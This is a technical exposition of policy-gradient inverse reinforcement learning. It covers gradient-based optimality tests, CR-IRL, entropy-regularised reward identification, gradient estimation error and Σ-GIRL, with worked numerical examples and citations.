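$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\ \le\ C\,\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big)\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi(a|s)},\qquad C=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}.$$

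The left side is the amount by which the policy $\pi$ falls short of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. The maximum on the right is the largest gain that the gradient predicts from shifting probability towards any other policy $\pi'$. The factor $C$ compares how often the two policies visit each state. If the gradient predicts no gain from any shift and $C$ is finite, the right side is zero and the policy must be optimal. This property is called gradient domination because the gradient bounds the shortfall.

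If a policy is not optimal, then in some state that the optimal policy visits, one action is better than the policy's average there. If the observed policy also visits that state, making the action slightly more likely will raise the return, and a tabular policy can make that change without changing its behaviour in other states. The argument therefore needs an observed policy that visits the states the optimal policy visits, and a policy class in which behaviour can be adjusted in each state separately.

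A policy that rarely visits the important states can have a tiny gradient and still be very bad. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives the example of a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy takes the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, and $H$ is large enough, the gradient's size is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With $H=1{,}000$ this is less than $10^{-119}$, although the policy's return is at least 125 below the best possible. For long chains the second derivatives are just as negligible, so checking for a maximum wouldn't help. The paper concludes that the size of the gradient can't support any claim of global optimality without further assumptions. A reward placed where the policy rarely goes will therefore pass the test for almost any policy.

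Neural network policies usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which causes another problem. The derivative of the return with respect to the score of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

$$d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If the policy almost always takes one action, that action is nearly the average itself, so its advantage is close to zero, and the other actions have tiny probabilities. Suppose a policy makes a single choice and picks an action that pays nothing 99.9% of the time, when the alternative pays 1. This is almost the worst possible policy, but the derivative is only about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a policy that picks both actions equally often. A very decisive policy will therefore have a small gradient under any reward of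 ordinary size.

Restricted policy classes fail for a different reason. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) describes a problem with two states, left and right. Moving loses 2 points, staying on the left loses 1, and staying on the right loses none. For any discount factor above 0.5, the best policy always chooses right. The restricted class has one parameter, the probability $\theta$ of choosing right, which is the same in both states. This class includes the best policy, at $\theta=1$.

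With a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the expected total cost is 10.5 at $\theta=0$, 12.0 at $\theta=0.1$, and 1.0 at $\theta=1$. A policy that always goes left gets worse if it goes right a little more often, so further training leaves it unchanged. It would have to go right about 65% of the time before its cost fell below 10.5 again. The worst policy in the class, at $\theta\approx0.32$, has a cost of 13.3 and a gradient of exactly zero.

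A tabular policy would escape from $\theta=0$. Given the costs of always going left, the best immediate improvement is to stay put in both states, by going left in the left state and right in the right state. The restricted class can't do this, because it has to behave the same way in both states. Bhandari and Russo show that a class has no bad stationary points if three conditions hold: the class is closed under such improvements, so that it always contains the improved policy; the improvement step has no bad stationary points of its own; and the starting states cover every state that an optimal policy visits.

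Tabular policies meet these conditions, and so do linear policies for linear-quadratic control with positive costs. For a stable linear policy there, a zero gradient is equivalent to optimality. Pirotta and Restelli ran GIRL's main comparison on linear-quadratic problems, so the comparison avoided the false passes that can occur elsewhere. A neural network may come close to meeting the conditions if it is flexible enough, and Bhandari and Russo bound the shortfall for approximately closed policy classes. But a policy with a few hand-built features, the kind researchers have often fitted for GIRL, has no such guarantee.

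### How many rewards does a policy rule out?

Each policy parameter supplies one equation that the reward has to satisfy, so a policy with few parameters rules out little. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the policy rank. This is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the parameters can change the table of action probabilities. With $k$ parameters, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions,

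$$\mathrm{rank}(\pi_\theta)\le\min\{k,\ |S||A|-|S|\}.$$

The subtraction is needed because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the last one is determined by the rest. The rank can also depend on the current parameter values, so two policies from the same class may have different ranks.

The zero-gradient condition leaves a space of possible value functions $Q^{\pi}$ with at least $\max\{|S||A|-k,\ |S|\}$ dimensions, where $k$ is the number of policy parameters. If the dynamics are known, each of these value functions corresponds to exactly one reward. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, $Q^{\pi}$ has 40 values. A policy with 5 parameters leaves at least 35 dimensions undetermined, and adding parameters can't reduce that number below 10.

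The 10 dimensions that always remain are the value functions that depend only on the state. Under the corresponding rewards, all actions in a state are equally good, so every policy is optimal. These rewards are the shaped versions of the zero reward. If a policy visits every state, gives every action some probability, and can adjust all those probabilities freely, these are the only rewards that pass the test. This is because a policy that just maximises its return mixes actions only when they are equally good.

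Under this plain notion of optimality, a policy that mixes all its actions can be optimal for an informative reward only if the policy class is limited. In the running example, the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, so it can't concentrate on the best action, and its choice of the best mean tells us something about the reward. If it could also shrink the spread, it could do better by acting less randomly, so the reward for being near 0.3 would no longer pass. An investigator who fits a simple policy to recorded behaviour therefore makes an assumption about which other policies were available. Metelli and colleagues see an advantage in simple policies, because they place fewer constraints on the reward, which makes it less likely to overfit accidental details of the recordings.

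### Compatible reward IRL

Metelli and colleagues use these ideas in an algorithm called compatible reward inverse reinforcement learning (CR-IRL). GIRL requires the investigator to supply reward features, but CR-IRL constructs them from the policy and then chooses among their combinations.

Its first phase finds value functions that make the gradient zero. By the policy gradient theorem, these are the functions $Q$ that satisfy

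$$\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)=0.$$

The gradient of the log-probability is called the score, so the condition is that $Q$ must be orthogonal to the score, with each state-action pair weighted by how often it occurs. CR-IRL builds a matrix from the scores at the recorded pairs and computes its null space with a standard decomposition.

For example, suppose a policy chooses once between left, middle and right, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, 1 and $e^{\theta}$. Its only parameter, $\theta$, shifts probability between left and right. At $\theta=0$ each action has probability one third, and the scores are $-1$, 0 and 1. The condition becomes $Q(\text{right})=Q(\text{left})$, which leaves two values free, the one shared by left and right and the one for the middle.

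The second phase turns value functions into rewards. One could recover the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state and action from $Q$, but this requires the transition probabilities. CR-IRL uses shaping instead, with the policy's own value $V^{\pi}(s)$ as the potential. The shaped reward is then

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s')\,|\,s,a]-V^{\pi}(s)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)=A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

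Computing this only requires subtracting the policy's average value in each state, so no model of the dynamics is needed. The subtraction also removes value functions that depend only on the state. In the three-action example, it leaves one dimension, the multiples of $(-1,\,2,\,-1)$. In the example with 10 states and a 5-parameter policy of full rank, it would reduce 35 dimensions to 25, as long as the recordings include every action in every state.

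The third phase selects a reward using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return. At a maximum, the return must not curve upwards in any direction. In the three-action example, the return under $(-1,\,2,\,-1)$ has a second derivative of $-2/3$ at $\theta=0$, so the policy is a maximum. Reversing the signs of the reward would make it a minimum. CR-IRL therefore infers a reward that favours the middle action. The policy picks that action only a third of the time, but no other value of $\theta$ would make it do so more often.

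When many rewards remain, Metelli and colleagues look for the one that penalises deviations from the observed parameters most sharply. They consider three criteria:

- The eigenvalue criterion makes the return fall as steeply as possible in its flattest direction. It requires semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices that is expensive for large problems. It can also fail if some parameters have no effect on the return, because the return is then completely flat in those directions.
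- The trace criterion maximises the total downward curvature over all directions. It copes with flat directions but still requires semidefinite programming.
- The heuristic criterion computes a Hessian for each reward feature separately. It discards features whose return curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, reverses the sign of those that curve only upwards, and weights the rest in proportion to their total curvature. A short formula gives these weights, so no search is necessary, but discarding features may exclude the best combination.

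All three can rule out rewards that put the policy at a minimum or saddle point, but like the gradient test, they are only local. CR-IRL also defines the reward only for the state-action pairs in the recordings. For all other pairs, Metelli and colleagues suggest a penalty, such as a large negative reward, to discourage a new policy from leaving the recorded behaviour.

### Why did new policies learn faster from the recovered reward?

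Metelli and colleagues tested CR-IRL on three simulated problems, mainly by training new policies on the rewards it recovered.

In the Taxi problem, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The demonstrator followed a softmax policy, in one version with added random actions, and CR-IRL used 100 trajectories. New policies trained with REINFORCE learned faster from CR-IRL's reward than from the true one, with or without the added noise. Maximum entropy IRL, an established method, did worse even with the reward features that CR-IRL had constructed, partly because it estimated the transition probabilities poorly.

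The linear-quadratic problem had one state variable, and the demonstrator's policy had one parameter. CR-IRL recovered a reward from 20 trajectories. New policies trained with this reward got closer to the demonstrator's parameter, and faster, than those trained with the true reward. CR-IRL also did better than GIRL, whether GIRL's features were the squares or the absolute values of the state and action.

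In the Car on the Hill problem, the demonstrator took a random action one time in ten, and CR-IRL again used 20 trajectories. The new policies were trained with fitted Q-iteration, which learns the values of actions rather than following a policy gradient. They still reached good performance in fewer iterations with the recovered reward than with the true one, and also outperformed a behavioural clone.

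Metelli and colleagues call the faster learning unexpected, and *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2020), the journal version of the work, repeats the finding. The way CR-IRL builds its reward may explain it. The true reward may come only at the end of a long task, so the learner has to work out which earlier actions led to it. CR-IRL builds its reward from advantages, which already include the later consequences of each action. If a demonstrator is optimal, its advantages are zero for its best actions and negative for worse ones, so a learner can choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Metelli and colleagues also note that this choice of potential helps reinforcement learning algorithms learn.

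Shaping may be only part of the explanation, because on the linear-quadratic problem CR-IRL's reward also did better than the plain advantage function. The preference for sharp curvature probably helped too. In the running example, gradient training with a step size of 0.05 reduces the distance from $\theta=0.3$ by 10% per step under the weights $(0.7,\,0.3)$, so halving it takes seven steps. If the reward is multiplied by five, one step halves the distance, although both rewards have the same optimal policy.

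Faster learning is therefore not evidence that CR-IRL found the true reward. A reward of 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other would make a deterministic demonstrator optimal whatever it was trying to achieve, and would also be very easy to learn from. Learning speed shows how directly the reward specifies which action to take. A better test would be to change the environment and check whether the reward still leads to the right behaviour. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for such tests, and also objected that the comparison with behavioural cloning used different policy models, which might explain the whole advantage.

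### Policies that are random on purpose

A different notion of optimality makes random behaviour much more informative. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The best policy then gives every action some probability, with better actions exponentially more likely. For two actions in the same state,

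$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}.$$

If $\lambda=1$ and a policy takes one action 80% of the time and the other 20%, the first must be worth $\log 4\approx1.39$ more than the second. Under the plain notion of optimality, the two actions would have to be worth the same, unless the policy class prevented the policy from taking the better one more often.

Cao and colleagues give the exact set of rewards that produce a given policy in this setting. If every action has a positive probability, the rewards are

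$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward, and under that reward $v(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$. With $v=0$, each action simply earns $\lambda$ times the log of its own probability. The terms with $v$ are potential shaping, with $-v$ as the potential.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 entries and the policy has 30 independent probabilities, so 10 dimensions of the reward remain undetermined. A fully flexible policy also leaves 10 undetermined without the entropy bonus, but with the bonus the rewards are shaped versions of $\lambda\log\pi$ rather than of zero. A zero reward now fits only the policy that chooses all actions equally often. The scale of the reward is also fixed if the investigator knows $\lambda$. The set excludes rewards for which the policy is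 a minimum or a saddle.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps. Besides shaping, the only reward changes that leave the policy unmoved are those made where the policy has zero probability of going.

All this depends on the policy being random for the assumed reason. If a faulty motor makes a robot take a wrong action 5% of the time, using the formula means treating those mistakes as evidence of how much the robot values that action. KL-regularised training of language models relies on a related assumption.

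### Choosing one reward from the set

Choosing between rewards that fit a policy equally well requires a further criterion. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest reward when the reward may change over time. One version of their method minimises the number of times the reward changes. It works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the minimum in polynomial time. The other version minimises the number of features needed to express the reward at all times. This is equivalent to minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard to do exactly, so they solve a convex approximation instead.

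Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator produces it. There is always exactly one such reward. Suppose there is only one state, $\lambda=1$, and the policy takes its two actions 80% and 20% of the time. The log-probabilities are $-0.22$ and $-1.61$, and shaping can only add the same constant to both. Adding 0.50 minimizes the average square and gives rewards of 0.28 and $-1.11$. The difference between them is still 1.39, as the policy requires. They say explicitly that their criterion selects a representative of the set of rewards that fit the policy and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

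If the true reward rarely changes, looking for a reward with few changes is a good way to find it, but nothing in the policy's behaviour can confirm that the true reward rarely changes. The same problem applies to choosing by simplicity or by curvature.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, grade every candidate reward instead of selecting one, based on how close the demonstrator's return under it comes to the best possible return. This would expose the false pass in Bhandari and Russo's example, where training leaves the policy of always going left in place even though it has a cost of 10.5 and the best policy has a cost of 1.0. But grading requires the best possible return for each candidate, and finding it usually means solving the reinforcement learning problem that the gradient test was meant to avoid.

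Observing behaviour in a second environment provides information that no selection criterion can. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies that optimise the same reward under different dynamics or discount factors can determine it up to a constant. Each policy is consistent with a set of rewards, and the true reward must belong to both sets. With 10 states and 4 actions, comparing the policies gives 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. The two settings must differ enough to make these equations independent. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

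## How accurate is the answer when it is estimated from samples?

Most of the worked examples so far assume that the investigator knows the policy and its gradients exactly. An investigator who has only recordings must estimate the policy's parameters by behavioural cloning and the Jacobian by averaging over trajectories. An error in either estimate can shift the inferred weights.

### Estimating the gradients

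REINFORCE multiplies each trajectory's summed scores by its discounted total of the feature. The average of these products has the right expected value, but single products vary a lot. Some of this variation is avoidable. An action at step ten can't affect what the policy collected at step three, yet REINFORCE multiplies the two. The estimator G(PO)MDP leaves such pairs out:

$$\hat g_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^n_l|s^n_l)\Big]\gamma^t\big(\phi_i(s^n_t,a^n_t)-b_t\big).$$

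REINFORCE multiplies each feature value by the scores of all actions in the episode, while G(PO)MDP uses only the scores of actions up to that step. The products G(PO)MDP omits average zero, so they contribute only noise. In a 50-step episode, REINFORCE includes 2,500 products and G(PO)MDP keeps 1,275. Ramponi (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes REINFORCE as the policy gradient estimator most affected by high variance.

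The number $b_t$ is a baseline, which the estimator subtracts from the feature value before multiplying. REINFORCE can also subtract a baseline from the trajectory's total. A baseline can reduce the noise considerably, and it doesn't change the expected result, because scores average to zero. They do so because a change in the parameters that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total.

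In the running example, the policy's mean is 0.3 and the correct weights are $(0.7,\,0.3)$. With 100 recorded actions and no baseline, the inferred weights are on average about 0.13 away from the correct ones. The best baseline reduces this to about 0.07. Adding 10 to both features doesn't change the correct weights, but without a baseline the investigator then needs about 63 times as many actions for the same accuracy, because the estimator multiplies every score by a number near 10. With the best baseline, the added constant has no effect.

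Ramponi gives the formula for that best baseline. For REINFORCE, one feature and one policy parameter, it is

$$b=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2F]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]},$$

where $g$ is the trajectory's total score for that parameter and $F$ is the discounted total of the feature. This is an average of $F$ that counts trajectories with large scores more heavily. G(PO)MDP uses a separate baseline for each time step. The expectations in the formula also have to come from data, and a strictly unbiased gradient would require separate recordings for them. In practice, as Ramponi notes, researchers use the same batch for both and hope that the bias is negligible compared with the reduction in noise.

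### Accuracy when the policy is known

Pirotta and Restelli tested GIRL's accuracy on linear-quadratic regulators of 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, using the 20 random weight vectors and five datasets per problem size mentioned earlier. They gave the algorithm the demonstrator's exact policy, so the only errors came from estimating gradients. They measured the largest error in any single weight.

On the two-dimensional problem, the baseline mattered more than the amount of data. The error was larger with 1,000 trajectories and no baseline than with 10 trajectories and a baseline. The regulator started at $-10$, far from its target, so every trajectory probably had a large cost regardless of the policy's random choices. This would have the same effect as adding a large constant to the features. Pirotta and Restelli dropped the versions without a baseline from the remaining tests.

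In 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, the error fell as the number of trajectories grew, and the choice between REINFORCE, G(PO)MDP and the natural-gradient method eNAC made no significant difference. The paper concludes that GIRL finds a good approximation of the reward from a few trajectories if the policy is known. But its error measure becomes less strict as the number of features grows. Twenty weights that sum to 1 average 0.05, so an error that would be minor with two features can be as large as a typical weight with twenty.

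### Accuracy when the policy has to be fitted

Ramponi and colleagues note in their work on observed learners that the parameters behavioural cloning finds approach the true ones as the data grow, under mild conditions: the policy class must contain the demonstrator's policy, and different parameters must produce different behaviour.

In the running example, the fitted mean is the average of the recorded actions. With 100 actions, its standard error is 0.05. The correct weights for a policy with mean $\theta$ are $(1-\theta,\,\theta)$, so if the investigator could compute exact gradients at the fitted mean, an error of 0.05 in the mean would cause an error of 0.05 in each weight.

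With estimated gradients the effect is less obvious, because the recorded actions come from the true policy while the scores come from the fitted one. Suppose the investigator fits a mean of 0.4 instead of 0.3 and then estimates the gradients from a separate, very large set of recordings. Without a baseline, the result is about $(0.79,\,0.21)$, so the second weight has fallen when it should rise with the mean. If the baseline is each feature's average value, the result is the correct $(0.7,\,0.3)$, because the fitting error multiplies only the part of the average that the baseline fails to remove. If the investigator fits the policy and estimates the gradients on the same recordings, the fitted scores sum to exactly zero, so a constant baseline in REINFORCE has no effect and the estimate is protected from the fitting error without one. With several states this protection is only partial,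 because the fitting error differs from state to state.

Pirotta and Restelli tested the whole procedure on a regulator with one state variable. The reward penalised the squared state and the squared action, and each episode started at a random point between $-3$ and 3. They fitted three kinds of policy to the recordings, all with normally distributed actions of fixed variance:

- a mean that is linear in the state, which is the form of the optimal policy
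- a cubic polynomial, which includes the linear form along with terms the policy doesn't need
- five radial basis functions (smooth bumps) spread between $-4$ and 4, which can only approximate a straight line.

With the cubic polynomial, the error in the weights still fell smoothly as the number of trajectories increased. With the radial basis functions, the error also fell smoothly for REINFORCE and G(PO)MDP with baselines, but for eNAC it did not fall even with 1,000 trajectories. Pirotta and Restelli suggest that eNAC is more sensitive to errors in the fitted policy. So an estimator that does as well as the others on a known policy can still fail on a fitted one. The problem was also easy, because there was only one free weight to find and all three families could match the demonstrator's policy exactly or approximate it.

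### How gradient errors become weight errors

Suppose the estimated gradient of each feature is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The correct weights would make the weighted sum of the gradients zero if the gradients were exact. With the estimated gradients, this sum equals a weighted average of the errors, so its length is at most $\varepsilon$. PGIRL returns the weights that make the sum as short as possible, so their distance from the correct weights depends on how much the weights have to change to move the sum by $\varepsilon$.

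Pirotta and Restelli prove that

$$\|\omega^E-\hat\omega\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{2\Big(1-\sqrt{1-(\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\Big)},$$

where $\omega^E$ are the correct weights, $\hat\omega$ are PGIRL's, and $\rho$ measures how spread out the gradients are. To find $\rho$, treat the estimated gradients as points and take the shape that has them as its corners, which is a line segment for two features and a triangle for three. Then $\rho$ is the radius of the largest ball of the same dimension that fits inside.

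The bound is about 0.10 when $\varepsilon/\rho$ is 0.1, about 0.52 when the ratio is 0.5, and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ when the ratio is 1. The largest distance between two points on the simplex is also $\sqrt2$, so the bound is uninformative once the gradient error reaches the radius.

In the running example, the gradients are $-0.6$ and 1.4. The segment between them has length 2, so $\rho=1$. If both estimates are too high by 0.2, PGIRL returns $(0.8,\,0.2)$ instead of $(0.7,\,0.3)$. The distance between these two answers is 0.14, and the bound is 0.20.

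The spread $\rho$ is small when the gradients are nearly parallel, even if each one is long. Take a policy with two parameters and three features, whose gradients are

$$g_1=(1,\,0),\qquad g_2=(-1,\,0.1),\qquad g_3=(-1,\,-0.1).$$

Suppose the gradients for three features are $g_1 = (1,\,0)$, $g_2 = (-1,\,0.1)$ and $g_3 = (-1,\,-0.1)$. The weights $(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25)$ cancel them. If sampling noise turns $g_1$ into $(1,\,0.1)$, an error a tenth as long as the gradient, the weights become $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$, and the second feature appears not to matter. The radius here is only about 0.095, smaller than the error, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. If $g_2$ and $g_3$ were $(-1,\,1)$ and $(-1,\,-1)$, the same error would change the weights only to $(0.5,\,0.225,\,0.275)$.

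The weight on the first feature is 0.5 in every case, and so is the combined weight on the other two. Only the split between those two is unreliable. This can easily happen with real features. If every change in a driver's behaviour affects fuel use and engine wear in almost the same proportion, the investigator can learn from the recordings how much the two matter together, but little about how much each matters separately. Pirotta and Restelli remove features that are exact combinations of others before running PGIRL. Features that are almost exact combinations remain, and the investigator has to merge them or collect enough data to tell them apart.

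This theorem takes the size of the gradient errors as given. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound for their observed learners that starts from the recordings and covers the errors from both cloning and gradient estimation. It applies to a policy with normally distributed actions whose mean is linear in features of the state, observed over one learning step. The error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. It grows if the recorded states vary too little to determine the policy's parameters.

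However, their bound also divides by the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the length of the shortest gradient that a weight vector of length 1 can produce. When the policy is already optimal for one of the candidate rewards, that length is zero and the bound is infinite, so the bound is useful only for a policy that is still improving. Ramponi and colleagues also point out that, for such learners, errors in the gradients cause a bias that observing more learning steps can't remove, although the bias had no noticeable effect in their experiments.

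### Σ-GIRL

When sampling noise gives the estimated Jacobian full rank, no weights make the gradient exactly zero, so GIRL picks the weights that make it shortest. This treats every entry of the Jacobian as equally reliable, but some may be far noisier than others, for instance because the policy acts more randomly in one direction.

Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, propose a method called Σ-GIRL that takes this into account. They treat the estimated Jacobian $\hat D$ as a noisy measurement of an unknown matrix $M$, with normally distributed errors whose covariance is $\Sigma/n$. They justify this by the central limit theorem, since $\hat D$ is an average over $n$ trajectories. The method then looks for the most likely $M$ that some weights send to zero:

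$$\min_{\omega}\ \min_{M:\,M\omega=0}\ \big\|\mathrm{vec}(\hat D-M)\big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here vec lists the entries of a matrix as one vector, and the subscript means that a change to an entry is penalized less the noisier that entry is. Uncertain entries can therefore change a lot, while well-measured ones stay nearly fixed.

For any given $\omega$, a formula provides the best $M$, which leaves a search over the weights alone:

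$$\hat\omega=\arg\min_{\omega}\ (\hat D\omega)^\top\Big[(\omega\otimes I_d)^\top\Sigma\,(\omega\otimes I_d)\Big]^{-1}(\hat D\omega).$$

As in GIRL, the weights lie on the simplex. The matrix $\omega\otimes I_d$ is a stack of identity matrices, each multiplied by one of the weights. The expression in square brackets equals $n$ times the covariance of the remaining gradient, $\hat D\omega$, so Σ-GIRL minimises the remaining gradient relative to its noise.

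For example, take two features and two policy parameters, with estimated gradients of $(-0.6,\,1.4)$ for the first parameter and $(-1,\,1)$ for the second. The weighted sum of the first row is zero when $\omega_1=0.7$, and that of the second when $\omega_1=0.5$. GIRL returns the midpoint, 0.6. Suppose the noise in the second row is ten times as large as in the first, and an error in a row affects both features equally. Σ-GIRL then counts the second row a hundredth as much and returns about 0.698.

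Ramponi and colleagues show that Σ-GIRL reduces to GIRL when all features have identical errors in each policy parameter, and the errors in different parameters are independent and of equal size. Identical errors are unrealistic, because the features usually measure different things. If every entry had an independent error of the same size, the bracket would equal $\|\omega\|^2$ times the identity matrix. Spreading the weight over many features would then average out the errors. A given remaining gradient would therefore be stronger evidence against evenly spread weights than against a reward with a single feature.

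Ramponi and colleagues also bound the expected error of the method:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\omega-\omega^E\|_2\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{16\,d\,q\,\|\Sigma\|_2}{s^2\,n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of policy parameters, $q$ the number of features, $\|\Sigma\|_2$ the largest variance in any direction, and $s$ the smallest non-zero singular value of the true Jacobian. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The value $s$ plays a similar role to the radius $\rho$ and is small when the feature gradients are nearly parallel. The bound also requires a unique set of correct weights and the true covariance $\Sigma$.

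The bound can be very loose. In the running example with 100 actions and no baseline, it is about 1.36, while the average error is about 0.13. The bound also assumes an unbiased estimate of the Jacobian at the demonstrator's true parameters, so it doesn't cover errors from behavioural cloning. $\Sigma$ describes only the noise in the gradient estimates, so if the policy is badly fitted, the answer can be wrong even when $\Sigma$ is small.

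The method needs more computation than GIRL. Its objective is generally not convex, so a search can stop at a suboptimal solution, and Ramponi reports using the best result from 5 or 25 random starts, depending on the experiment. Each evaluation takes on the order of $d^3+d^2q^2$ operations, whereas PGIRL's operation count grows only linearly with $d$. With a million policy parameters and ten features, the covariance matrix alone would have $10^{14}$ entries.

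An approximation makes the problem convex again by calculating the noise of the remaining gradient once, for a reward that weights all features equally, and using that value for every candidate reward. The thesis bounds how much worse the resulting solution can be.

### Tests of Σ-GIRL

The first test was a two-dimensional linear-quadratic problem in which the policy had to reach the origin without using large actions. The features were the negative squares of the two state variables and the two actions, and the true weights were equal. The demonstrator's actions had a variance of 0.1 in one direction and 2 in the other. Over 100 runs, Σ-GIRL recovered weights closer to the true ones than GIRL did, and the policies that were optimal for its rewards earned more under the true reward. It also beat relative entropy IRL (REIRL), even though REIRL also learned from a second dataset of randomly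 chosen actions. Ramponi and colleagues say they chose the unequal variances to make the benefit of modelling the noise easy to see, so the test shows that the method works as intended in favourable conditions, but not how large the benefit usually is.

The second test was a continuous gridworld, a square area in which an agent moves towards a goal and should avoid a border region. Two features described the region the agent was in, and one penalised large movements. Ramponi and colleagues compared Σ-GIRL with GIRL, REIRL and CSI, the classification-based method from the mountain car comparison. With 30 trajectories, Σ-GIRL recovered the true weights almost exactly. GIRL also found good weights, while REIRL and CSI did significantly worse.

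The policy's mean was a linear function of 81 radial basis functions for each of two coordinates, which gives 162 parameters and a Jacobian with 486 entries. Thirty trajectories alone can't determine the covariance of these entries, so the method relies on a standard statistical correction to make the estimated covariance usable. The result was accurate despite this correction.

Two things may have helped Σ-GIRL in this comparison. First, the true weights were in the ratio 1 to 100 to 0, so one feature had 99% of the weight. That is near a corner of the simplex, where the ban on negative weights removes many of the errors that noise could otherwise cause. Second, distance from the true weights is a harsh measure for CSI, which, as Pirotta and Restelli point out, looks for some reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal and does not aim to recover the true one. The returns of the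 policies trained on its rewards are a fairer test, but CSI did badly on those too.

### Grouping agents by reward

When there are few recordings of each agent, the investigator may get better estimates by pooling recordings from agents that optimise the same reward. Grouping agents by behaviour could separate some that share a reward, because one reward can have several optimal policies. Ramponi and colleagues instead group agents by reward, using the likelihood that Σ-GIRL assigns to each agent's recordings under any given reward weights.

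Their algorithm uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems in which the groups and their properties are both unknown. The investigator chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm starts with random weights for each. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, it computes the probability that agent $i$ belongs to group $j$:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_j\,p(D_i|\omega_j)}{\sum_{h=1}^{k}\alpha_h\,p(D_i|\omega_h)},$$

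where $\alpha_j$ is the current estimate of the share of agents in group $j$ and $p(D_i|\omega_j)$ is the likelihood of agent $i$'s recordings $D_i$ under the group's weights. In the second step, it updates the shares and runs Σ-GIRL for each group on all agents at once, counting each agent in proportion to $z_{ij}$ and its number of trajectories. It computes every agent's Jacobian at that agent's own policy, so it never has to average different behaviours into a single policy.

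The test was a gridworld with puddles between the start and the goal. One group of agents walked through the puddles. The other group had three agents that avoided them: one always went up first, one always went down first, and one chose at random. The competing method was maximum-likelihood IRL (MLIRL), which also uses expectation-maximisation but has to recompute the values of actions for each new guess at the reward. Σ-GIRL grouped the agents more accurately. Grouping also helped Σ-GIRL recover the right weights, which it could not do from the agent that always went up first until it combined that agent with the one that always went down first.

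It was also much faster:

| Demonstrations per agent | Σ-GIRL (seconds) | MLIRL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 60.96 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 62.20 |
| 30 | 1.21 | 69.22 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 93.23 |

These timings, unlike those comparing GIRL with PGIRL, include a method that repeatedly solves for the agent's best behaviour, and they differ by a factor of roughly 50 to 60. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the set-up. MLIRL needs a finite set of actions, so Ramponi and colleagues had to divide the continuous movements into discrete ones for it. They also kept the settings from MLIRL's original paper, although they describe the method as needing careful tuning.

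## What does the method return when no candidate reward fits exactly?

With real recordings, GIRL usually can't find weights that make the policy gradient exactly zero. The gradient that remains under the best-fitting reward is called the residual gradient. It can appear because the policy optimises a reward outside the candidate family, the policy isn't optimal, or there are too few recordings to estimate the policy and its gradients well.

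These causes can look the same. In the running example, where the two features reward numbers close to 0 and close to 1, suppose the investigator observes a mean of $\theta=1.2$. The feature gradients are then $-2.4$ and $-0.4$. Both are negative, so no weights on the simplex can make them cancel. The combined gradient is $-0.4-2\omega_1$, which is closest to zero at $\omega_1=0$, so GIRL returns $(0,\,1)$ with a residual of 0.4.

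The policy may be optimising $-(a-1.2)^2$, which is outside the family of candidate rewards. It may be aiming for 1 and consistently overshooting. Or its true mean may be 1, and the recorded actions happened to be high. With five recorded actions, the standard error of the mean is 0.22, so chance could easily explain the high average. With 100 actions, it is 0.05, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

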